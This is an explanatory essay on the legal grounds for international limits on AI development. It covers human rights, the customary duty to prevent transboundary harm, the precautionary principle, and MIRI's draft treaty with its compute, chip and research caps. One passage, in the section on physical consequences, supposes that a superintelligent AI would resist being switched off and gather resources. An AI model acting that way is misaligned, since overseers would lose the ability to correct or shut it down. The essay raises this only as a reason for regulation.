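# Legal grounds for international restrictions on AI development: human rights and catastrophic risk

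## What a legal ground is and what could be restricted

States restrict some dangerous technologies by treaty, including nuclear and chemical weapons, and they could restrict the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. People who want such restrictions usually argue either that AI violates or endangers human rights, or that it might cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. These two arguments draw on different parts of international law and lead to different rules.

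The European Union's AI Act forbids "social scoring", which is using AI to rate people over a period of time by their behaviour or personal traits, when the score leads to worse treatment that is either in an unrelated part of their lives or out of proportion to what they did. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, would forbid using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI model. The scoring ban restricts a use of AI but not the underlying software. A bank may still use AI to judge whether a borrower will repay a loan, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, provided it sticks to relevant financial data and treats people proportionately. The training ban would apply before anyone has used the model, and almost regardless of what the developer wants it for, though the treaty's technical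 body could approve exceptions such as narrow medical models.

The stated reasons differ just as much. *Prohibited practices*, a guide to the AI Act from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the aims of the scoring ban as human dignity, equality and privacy, along with other rights and values. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft gives one primary purpose, to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

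### Three jobs for a legal ground

A legal ground is the reason in law behind a restriction, and it can do three quite different jobs.

A legal ground can oblige states to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life already requires states to regulate AI that might wipe out humanity, even while scientists disagree about how likely that is. If this is right, a government that does nothing is already breaking the law, even without a new treaty.

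A legal ground can permit states to act even when somebody has a legal claim against the action. In a quarantine, for example, public safety allows the state to limit a traveller's right to liberty for a while. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, point out that human rights law already contains many rules on such limits, which also cover involuntary commitment and pre-trial detention. Usually the limit must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and go no further than necessary, which lawyers call the proportionality test. An AI ban would also face legal claims, for example from companies that own the chips or researchers who want to publish. Permission is weaker than obligation, though, and a health ministry that may quarantine travellers often has no duty to do so.

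Finally, a ground can establish the purpose that governments and judges use to interpret a treaty. Under Article 31 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), they give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and "in the light of its object and purpose". The context includes the preamble. Suppose a treaty bans training above a computing limit, and a developer stays below it by reusing parts of models that other people trained earlier. A court may have to decide whether the computing used to train those older models counts toward the limit. It has a good reason to count it if the preamble names human extinction as the danger, but that reason mostly disappears if the preamble mentions only discrimination. Because Article 31 starts from the words, a court can't interpret a ban on scoring people as a ban on training models, however grave the treaty's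 purpose.

The EU's scoring ban is meant to protect human dignity, but that purpose did not give the EU the power to enact it. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it power in their treaties. For the scoring ban, the Bundesnetzagentur cites Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is meant to keep the internal market uniform. Some of the Act's limits on policing, such as the one on live facial recognition, rest on a separate clause about data protection. States negotiating a treaty don't face this particular problem, because every state has the capacity to conclude treaties under Article 6 of the Vienna Convention.

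### How states make international law

The world has no legislature, so it is harder to say where a legal ground comes from than it would be within one country. The usual starting point is Article 38 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945), the founding text of the UN's main court, which lists what the court must apply. The list begins with treaties, followed by custom, which is what states generally do because they accept it as law, and then general principles that national legal systems share, such as good faith. Court decisions and the writings of leading scholars serve only as aids for working out what the rules are. In practice, the sources are less separate than the list suggests because, as Crawford notes in *The sources of international law*, they influence each other.

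General principles matter more for AI than their place on the list suggests, because they bind even states that have never signed an agreement on AI. Druzin and colleagues count the precautionary principle among them. It holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope, so its strength as a ground for restricting AI depends a good deal on that debate.

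Governments also adopt declarations that are not legally binding. Alexander and Simon compare two human rights texts that protect life. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights does so in Article 3 and is not binding, while the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does so in Article 6 and is a binding treaty. Much of what governments have agreed about AI is also non-binding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists the OECD's 2019 principles, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and the G7's 2023 Hiroshima process, none of which creates treaty obligations. It also lists the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues call the first legally binding AI treaty. Non-binding texts still have some legal weight. Litigants and companies routinely cite the human rights ones, according to *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026).

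Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. The main exception is that a treaty rule can slowly become customary law, which also binds outside states, if enough states follow the rule because they accept it as law.

Treaties ordinarily do not bind companies directly, and companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their governments therefore have to apply any treaty restriction to them. MIRI's draft takes the usual approach, in which each state promises not to run prohibited training itself and not to permit it within its jurisdiction. Human rights law similarly places most formal duties on states, including the duty to make sure that private actors respect people's rights.

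### Where a restriction can apply

An AI system passes through several stages, from an idea in a research paper to a tool people use, and a rule can apply at any of them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines which stages governments could still control in practice. The table lists six points in this process, with rules or proposals for each.

| Point of restriction | What the rule controls | Example |
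|---|---|---|
| Research | Methods that make powerful AI easier to build | MIRI's draft restricts work on much cheaper training and on training spread across many sites |
| Chips | Production, sale and housing of AI processors | The same draft moves clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into monitored facilities |
| Training | The computation that produces a model | The same draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations |
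| Possession | Keeping a copy of a finished model | A duty to delete a dangerous model, which Barnett thinks outsiders could not verify |
| Release | Selling a model or making it available | The EU's prohibitions cover "placing on the market" |
| Use | What people do with the system | The EU bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons |

Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues for stopping dangerous models at the training stage, mainly because training takes far more chips than running the finished model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised processors, while running it takes a single cluster of a few. The model is a file, and the largest openly available ones are around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once such a file exists, a state that has deleted every copy may be unable to prove it to a rival. Governments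 that wanted to control possession or use would then have to monitor small clusters everywhere.

MIRI has a stake in this conclusion, since Barnett's plan builds on MIRI's draft treaty. The gap between training and running a model exists regardless of who points it out, though Barnett accepts that future developments might narrow it. More importantly, the argument only works for dangers that come with the model itself. A modest system can score citizens or infer an employee's mood, so a cap on large training runs would do little for the people the EU's bans protect.

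Research is the most awkward item in the table to restrict. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on it to hold AI back for more than a few months, because better methods keep reducing the computing power a given ability requires. Checking compliance might mean tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

A rule about training must specify which training it covers. Most current proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, and 10²⁴ FLOP is a trillion trillion operations. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so sixteen of them would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴. MIRI's limits on chips and on training therefore complement each other,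 because a group with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would struggle to carry out a prohibited run.

Lawmakers care about danger, but nobody can measure the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet, so compute is used as a proxy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the practical case for it. A developer's planned compute can trigger an audit before the training run begins. The burden is also narrow, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year. Developers below the compute threshold are exempt from the heavier rules.

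Thresholds for training compute can trigger very different rules. In the EU, training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities", according to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The presumption gives the developer extra duties but does not ban the model. A United States executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ before a later administration revoked it. MIRI's draft would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed the EU threshold as of 2025, starting with GPT-4, so its draft would forbid training runs of a size that companies had already completed many times.

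A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, an ability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in about two years. At a factor of 60, the same drop would take about seven months. The EU's law requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when technical change makes this necessary, and MIRI's draft gives a similar task to its technical body.

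Computing done after training is harder to address by changing the threshold. A developer can get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design but only 10²⁴ in another that makes up the difference while running. None of the thresholds that Ansari surveys accounts for this. Ansari concludes that training compute is a useful first filter but cannot be the whole regime, and this seems right for a treaty too.

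### The two grounds and their overlap

The human-rights ground is the claim that AI must be restricted because it violates or endangers rights that states already have a duty to uphold. The catastrophic-risk ground is the claim that AI must be restricted because it might cause death or disruption on a vast scale, regardless of whose rights are involved.

The human rights and catastrophic risk grounds overlap on loss of life, because mass death is also a mass violation of the right to life. Nothing in the wording of that right excludes a threat for being too large. Alexander and Simon read existing law as giving states a responsibility to protect humans from being killed by AI as individuals, as communities and as a species. They add that human extinction by AI would likely qualify as a crime against humanity. Druzin and colleagues base their whole argument on this overlap, taking their account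 of the danger from writers on extinction and the duty from human rights law.

Outside the overlap, a harm may fit one ground but not the other. Social scoring can ruin somebody's life without any risk of catastrophe, and some feared catastrophes are hard to describe as a violation of anyone's rights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Druzin and colleagues adopt, covers extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable future development, but it is not obvious who holds a right to that potential.

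Human rights can also count against a restriction. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) treats them as a constraint on how people may use technologies such as AI, but also raises the possibility that some advanced technologies are, or will become, necessary for fulfilling those rights. There are duties not to harm people and duties to help those who lack the basics of a decent life, so an opponent of a training ban could accept every premise about rights and still argue that the ban withholds medicines or schooling from people who have a claim to them. This objection also applies to a ban justified by catastrophic risk, but there it raises a concern separate from the ban's justification. When the ban is justified by human rights, the objection appeals to that same justification.

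### Why grounds matter when states can simply agree

States can sign a ban without an existing duty to do so. They may agree to stop training large models for any lawful reason, including fear of one another. The Vienna Convention voids treaties obtained through the unlawful threat or use of force, and treaties that conflict with a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart. A freely negotiated cap on training should fall into neither category.

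A treaty's legal ground also affects how the other parties may respond when one party cheats. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they may suspend or end the treaty only over a "material" breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Hiding a mid-sized chip cluster would probably be easier to call a material breach of a treaty meant to prevent extinction than of one meant to ensure fair treatment. Article 60 also prevents states from using another party's breach to suspend or end provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect the human person. A rights-based ban has some chance of qualifying for this exception, whereas a numerical cap on compute looks more like arms control, where states expect to be released if a rival cheats.

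A prior duty would matter most when a state leaves the treaty. MIRI's draft lets a state withdraw on twelve months' notice, after which the treaty no longer binds it. But under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal does not cancel obligations that the state has under international law independently of the treaty. If Druzin and colleagues' reading of the right to life is correct, the departing state must still regulate AI that threatens human survival. Otherwise, unless another duty applies, it may lawfully start a training run that the treaty prohibits on the day its notice expires.

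## The duty to prevent serious harm across borders when the risk is uncertain

Under customary law, every state must take care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. This duty of prevention may cover dangerous AI, even for a state that leaves an AI treaty or never joins one. If it does, governments that host frontier developers must already act to prevent such harm.

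The argument that this duty covers AI has four premises: states must prevent significant harm to one another, a small chance of disaster counts as a risk of such harm, scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay, and advanced AI is dangerous enough to qualify. Hardly any government disputes the first premise when it concerns smoke or river water. It is harder to extend it to software, and to a danger that experts disagree about.

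### Where the duty comes from

The classic case is about a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose fumes drifted into Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal decided that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures a neighbour by fumes, provided there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. That condition would defeat any claim about a future AI catastrophe, because the injury has not happened yet. But the law has since moved from proven injury to risk. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change, an authoritative but non-binding answer to a question from the UN General Assembly. The court held that the duty can arise before anyone has suffered harm, if there is a risk of significant harm later.

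British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice ruled that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. People who want to apply the duty to AI rely on this case because it did not concern environmental harm.

The most detailed account of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that writes down and develops international law. Its articles never became a treaty. The General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). They bind states only where they reflect customary international law. Judges still use them, and the 2025 climate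 opinion quotes the commentary.

Article 3 requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimise the risk. The standard is due diligence, so a state that did everything it reasonably could has not broken the duty, even if the harm still occurs.

A state's duty of due diligence includes changing its laws when they are inadequate. After the American Civil War, the United States brought a claim against Britain over Confederate warships built in British shipyards. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care a government ordinarily takes in its domestic affairs. The International Law Commission recounts that the tribunal found this too narrow, because a neutral state also had to amend its laws when they were insufficient. By the same reasoning, a government today could not excuse its failure to stop an AI training run by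 saying that no statute allowed it to.

A government would still have this duty if a private company were doing the training. The International Court of Justice said that, for greenhouse gases, due diligence requires states to regulate private emitters. A state that fails to do so is responsible for its own omission, so there is no need to prove that it controlled the company.

### A small chance of disaster

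Most estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are well below certainty, so it matters how the law treats low probabilities. Article 2 of the International Law Commission's articles covers both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The Commission intended the second category for what it calls ultrahazardous activities, where harm is rare but grave. The test is the combined effect of probability and magnitude, so a very low probability of harm that is only significant falls outside the article.

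The Commission also defines risk objectively, as what a properly informed observer would recognize, so a developer's sincere belief that its model is safe does not determine whether the model poses a risk. An activity that looked safe at the start can come under the articles later if new scientific knowledge reveals a weakness in it.

Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 80 million. If the run takes place in the United States, about 77 million of those are in other countries, and only these count toward a duty to prevent cross-border harm. The duty would plainly cover a chemical plant that was sure to kill a hundred people across a border. The training run's expected death toll abroad is far higher, and even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean 8,000 expected deaths worldwide.

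No article or judgment, however, sets a number of expected deaths above which an activity becomes unlawful, and the International Law Commission leaves the meaning of "significant" to be decided case by case. This is sensible because if courts simply multiplied probability by the number of victims, any far-fetched scenario with 8 billion victims would create legal duties. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of it comes to 80 expected deaths. The informed-observer standard excludes such scenarios, but it also means that someone has to defend the 1% estimate, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it.

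If a court accepted the 1% figure anyway, the state would owe a duty of care in proportion to the hazard. Suppose the government requires outside testing, monitors the run and keeps the power to halt it, and that this halves the risk to 0.5%. The expected death toll would still be 40 million, yet the state might have met its duty if no further measure were reasonably available. Many people would find that absurd, and it is probably the best reason for wanting a treaty with a fixed limit instead. But the Commission explains "minimize" as reducing the possibility of harm to the lowest point, so a government that could easily cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.1% would have to do it.

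### Are the consequences of AI "physical"?

Article 1 limits the articles to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission wanted to exclude harm caused by monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. The articles would therefore not cover an AI boom that ruined another country's export industries, or, presumably, chatbot propaganda.

The commentary is stricter than the article. It requires the activity to have a physical quality and the harm to flow from that quality. The Commission gives the example of a weapons stockpile. Storing weapons carries an inherent risk of a disastrous accident because the materials can explode or burn, but the use of those weapons in a war is not a consequence of storing them.

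Misuse of AI resembles the war in this example. If a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, the deaths are a physical harm, but they depend on the terrorist's choice. Loss of control is closer to the accident, because a superintelligent system could be dangerous even if nobody decided to misuse it. Following Nick Bostrom, Druzin and colleagues argue that such a system would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both would make almost any goal easier to reach.

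Even so, AI differs from explosives in the respect that matters under the commentary, which is whether the danger comes from physical qualities. A data centre gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity, but the risk of deaths abroad comes from what the model can work out and do, which would be much the same on different hardware. On a strict reading of the commentary, AI falls outside the articles even in the strongest case for including it.

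A lawyer for the other side has two decent answers. The first is that Article 1 requires only the *consequences* to be physical, and a failed power grid or an epidemic meets that requirement. The second is that the Commission adopted the limit to keep its topic manageable, which is no evidence that the customary duty has the same limit, and *Corfu Channel* contains no such limit. The second answer seems better, but a lawyer who sets the articles aside can no longer rely on their helpful sentence about low-probability disasters and has to find that rule in custom.

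### What the 2025 climate opinion adds

The closest authority in customary international law is the International Court of Justice's climate opinion. The court said that whether an activity poses a risk of significant harm depends on both probability and severity, and that the required standard becomes more demanding as either increases. It rejected some states' argument that the duty covered only direct cross-border harm, like the Trail fumes, and not a cumulative global process. It also held that the duty applies when many states and companies contribute to a danger and each one's share is hard to identify. That would be useful for AI if the danger came from several companies racing one another rather than from a single reckless one.

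The court broke due diligence down into parts, and most of them would make sense for AI:

- laws that cover private operators, with monitoring and enforcement
- active efforts to obtain the scientific information needed to judge the risk
- attention to international standards, including non-binding ones
- risk assessment, and sometimes notice to other states and consultation with them

More capable states must do more, so for AI the heaviest burden would fall on the United States and China. The non-binding declarations on AI that governments have already adopted have some legal use as standards.

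It is a separate question how strict the standard would be for AI. The court called it "stringent" for climate change, where it regarded the risk as "indisputably established" based on reports from the UN's climate science panel. Scientists agree far less about the risk from AI. Druzin and colleagues themselves place extinction by AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute. They cite a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language processing, over a third of whom thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, though the survey measured only opinions. An industry group, the Chamber of Progress, dismissed such fears as "speculative fiction" when it opposed a Californian AI safety bill. The severity of the feared harm makes the standard stricter, while doubt about its probability makes it less strict, and the court gave no formula for combining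 the two.

There is a reasonable case that the duty to prevent significant harm extends beyond the environment. *Corfu Channel* was about mines, and in its climate opinion the International Court of Justice took part of its test for due diligence from a 2007 judgment on genocide. In 1996 the court had also described the environment as "the living space, the quality of life and the very health of human beings", which an AI disaster could damage. But the duty to prevent genocide came from a treaty, and throughout the climate opinion the court wrote about a duty to prevent significant harm *to the environment*. It also repeated that a court may not "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". The court did not extend the duty to AI, though a future court could do so without much difficulty.

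The same doubt affects one of the opinion's most discussed findings, that the duty to protect the climate is owed to all (*erga omnes*), so any state may complain of a breach even if it has suffered no injury. Such a state can demand that the conduct stop, with guarantees against repetition, but it cannot claim compensation for itself. The court reasoned that all states share an interest in "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". Jahn, Vinken and El Mahmoud (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, see this protection of commons as central to a wider change in international law. A privately owned AI model on privately owned chips is not a commons, though one could argue that human survival is a more basic shared interest than the high seas.

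Whether the duty to prevent harm is owed to all states may matter less for extinction risk than for a regional disaster. If a training run endangers everyone, every state is likely to be affected and can demand prevention on its own behalf. In a regional disaster, an obligation owed to all would help distant states that wanted to complain on behalf of the victims.

### Precaution

The precautionary principle is meant to address scientific doubt. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, scientific doubt should not delay "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The declaration is not binding, and Principle 15 is about the environment.

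Courts have since given the principle more force. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor seabed mining companies, a role somewhat like hosting an AI developer. It said that a state does not meet its duty of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", and it saw a trend towards precaution becoming part of customary law. In 2024 the same tribunal advised that states must apply precaution to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, and that "scientific certainty is not required". The International Court of Justice adopted the 2011 reasoning in its climate opinion, adding that precaution guides states "where applicable".

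AI probably meets the low threshold of "plausible indications", but all three opinions concern the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary authority in their footnotes. In its 1998 *Hormones* decision, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that precaution "still awaits authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In the 2006 *Biotech* case, a WTO panel noted that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, a scholar who supports a strong duty of precaution for the environment, wrote in 2007 that the principle does not extend beyond the environment in general international law.

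Druzin and colleagues reply that precaution has already spread to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and that it began as a way of protecting human beings. Both points are true, but many of their examples outside the environment come from particular treaties or from EU law, where governments chose to adopt the principle. Those examples are weaker evidence of a rule that binds all states whether or not they have agreed to it. The 2025 opinion has made some of the WTO's doubts about environmental law out of date, but it leaves open whether such a rule exists in other fields.

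Lawyers also disagree about what precaution does where it applies, and there are roughly three versions.

The mildest version of the precautionary principle permits a government to act before the evidence is conclusive. WTO judges have accepted, for instance, that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific view if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A state that restricted AI could use this to defend itself against complaints under economic treaties, although precaution does not cancel its obligations under them. This version has the firmest support of the three, but it does not require a government to act.

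A stronger version of precaution requires action. The International Court of Justice judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade thought that precaution could amount to an obligation to act without conclusive evidence, and the 2011 seabed opinion suggests the same. In a case about electronic cigarettes, the EU's top court held that lawmakers had to act once they knew of serious scientific information about possible health risks from a fairly new product. Druzin and colleagues need this stronger version, which they propose to enforce through the human right to life. The climate opinion now supports it for the environment, in the sense that a state may not ignore a plausible risk. But the required action can be as modest as commissioning a proper assessment.

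The most demanding version of the duty shifts the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to carry out a dangerous activity must first show that it is safe. The UN General Assembly's 1982 World Charter for Nature states that where the possible harm is not fully understood, "the activities should not proceed". Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste had to report studies showing that dumping would not be hazardous. Druzin and colleagues want to place the same burden on AI developers, arguing that developers should understand their own products. In practice this would come close to a ban, since no developer can claim to fully understand what a frontier model might do.

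Under general international law, uncertainty about a risk does not shift the burden of proof. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a shared river, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting their treaty but that it did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues concede that reading precaution as shifting the burden lacks enough international support.

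The International Court of Justice's climate opinion does shift the burden of proof, but because of a refusal to cooperate, not scientific uncertainty. The Court said that a state outside the climate treaties that does not cooperate with their members in an equivalent way has "the full burden of demonstrating" that it meets its customary duties. If most states joined an AI treaty, a court could take the same approach to those that stayed out, provided it first accepted a customary duty about AI.

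### The cost-benefit objection

Critics say that precaution takes account of AI's risks but not its benefits. The law professor John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are large and certain while there is no consensus that it threatens human existence, so regulation aimed at that threat should wait until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warn that precaution based on exaggerated fears will slow growth and social progress, and say that existing or more carefully designed rules could deal with the real problems. Druzin and colleagues quote all three and trace the objection to *Laws of Fear* (2005) by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids both regulation and inaction.

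Druzin and colleagues then use Sunstein's work to answer the critics. Sunstein made an exception for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for them. In such cases "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense", and regulators need less evidence that the harm is probable, though they should still choose the least costly way of achieving that margin. Druzin and colleagues read the phrase "cost-effective measures" in the Rio Declaration the same way, as requiring governments to avoid waste but not to prove that the benefits of acting exceed the costs.

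This is a good reply to anyone who cites Sunstein to justify doing nothing. It also weakens McGinnis's advice to wait, which is sensible only if clear evidence will arrive before the harm does. During the 1991 climate negotiations, Vanuatu's ambassador objected to waiting for conclusive proof, saying, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

The critics have more legal support than the reply suggests. Under Article 10 of the International Law Commission's articles, states consulting about a risky activity should weigh its social, economic and technical advantages against the potential harm, so benefits are part of the duty of prevention itself. Those benefits could be large. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI medicine prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save 80 million lives in a little over thirteen years, which equals the expected deaths from the 1% training run. This comparison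 leaves out everyone who would never be born after an extinction, and it assumes that only the dangerous kind of AI could deliver the medicine. If narrower systems could deliver most of it, the balance would change completely, because states should also consider less dangerous alternatives under Article 10. The objection is serious against a total ban but has little force against testing and monitoring, which would sacrifice far less.

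### Regulate, cooperate or ban

Suppose a court accepted the whole argument and a company was planning a much larger training run than any before. Under the International Law Commission's articles, its government would have to require authorisation in advance and base the decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad. If the assessment found a risk of significant harm, the government would have to notify the states likely to be affected, possibly every state in the world, and give them the available technical information. It would then have to wait up to six months for their replies before deciding, and consult any state that asked. This amounts to a licensing system with international notice, which is considerably more than most proposals for light regulation contain.

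The duty of prevention also requires much less than a ban. The Commission deliberately gave affected states no veto. If consultations fail, the state of origin may go ahead, as long as it takes the others' interests into account. Even a failure to take preventive measures does not make the activity itself unlawful. A government may have to stop a developer that breaks the terms of its licence, and one could argue that "all appropriate measures" means prohibition when nothing milder works. But that argument depends on a further factual premise, that no amount of testing or supervision can make training such a model acceptably safe, and the duty of prevention does not establish this.

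The duty to cooperate falls somewhere in between. When Ireland challenged a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea in 2001, the law-of-the-sea tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the plant's risks. Druzin and colleagues reasonably treat this as a model for AI. The International Court of Justice went further on climate change, saying that states have no duty to conclude treaties but must make good-faith efforts to find appropriate forms of collective action. If the same holds for AI, a government breaks the law by refusing even to discuss the danger, but it may still decline to sign a moratorium after negotiating seriously.

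## Treaty drafts that rest on the risk of human extinction

The duty of prevention leaves a government free to refuse a ban on AI training once it has negotiated in good faith, so people who want a ban need a treaty. A few have drafted one, and MIRI's draft is the most detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text and the reasons for each of its fifteen articles, so readers can check how far the rules follow from the risk of extinction.

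### From the preamble to a ban

In the preamble, the states say they are alarmed that building superintelligence would kill everyone and bring "the end to all human endeavor". They also promise to try to preserve access to AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues took this pattern from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which starts with the devastation of nuclear war and then turns to the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology.

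The case for the treaty rests on a weaker claim than this wording suggests. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, but Scher and colleagues ask governments to accept only that a 10% chance of extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, is already intolerable. A government that accepted only this could ask to replace "would" with "could" in the preamble without changing any of the articles.

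Under Article I, each state promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, lets the recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, and it did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring their own. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as an all-out nuclear war, so by their standard a treaty that stopped all but four countries from building one would be a failure.

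A ban on superintelligence alone would be almost impossible to apply. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition fits the treaty's purpose, but nobody can safely test for that capability, and a developer could always deny trying to build it. The draft therefore extends the ban to activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector has to prove only that a training run was too big.

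### Why the training limits are so low

Article IV bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first give the treaty's technical body access to its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. Post-training, which is further training of a finished model, has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP.

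The draft limits post-training because its cap on training comes too late for many large models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025, and developers have released many of them for anyone to download. People could keep using these models but not improve them much. For a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the limit allows about 1% more compute.

MIRI's draft treaty sets its computing cap below systems that people already use because the computing needed for superintelligence is unknown. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges this uncertainty. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's statistical error will fall as training grows, but not which abilities will appear, and even the error prediction assumes that methods and data stay the same. MIRI calls the cap a "gamble" that 10²⁴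 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty starts.

A run of that size would have cost around a million dollars in 2025, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, used about four times as much computing. MIRI did not think the frontier models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense. It set its limit below them to leave a margin for error and because it expected methods to improve during the year or two before a treaty took effect.

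Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical caps. The treaty is a decent precedent for the form of the rule, but its negotiators knew what a 150-kiloton bomb does, and nobody has comparable knowledge about a future 10²⁴ FLOP model.

### Limits on chips and research

The cap would have little effect if anyone could train in secret, so Article V gives states 120 days to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips and place it under monitoring. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are.

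In training, an H100 might run at 40% of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would then reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume that the chips run at 50% of their top speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles that speed. On either calculation, the owner of a small unmonitored cluster can reach the range that requires approval within weeks, but needs years to reach the prohibited range.

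However, the owners of a hundred 16-chip clusters could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days by working together, if being in different places didn't slow them down. This would be illegal, because the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster. But MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters of around 16 chips, which is one reason Article VIII restricts research on training across many sites.

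Article VIII also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips, because this research reduces the computing needed for a given ability. States must either monitor such research or prohibit it, and they may not fund, teach or publish the prohibited kind. If the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a job that needs 16 H100 chips would need only one after about two and a half years. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, according to MIRI, so an ordinary PC could do the same job after about four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

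Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

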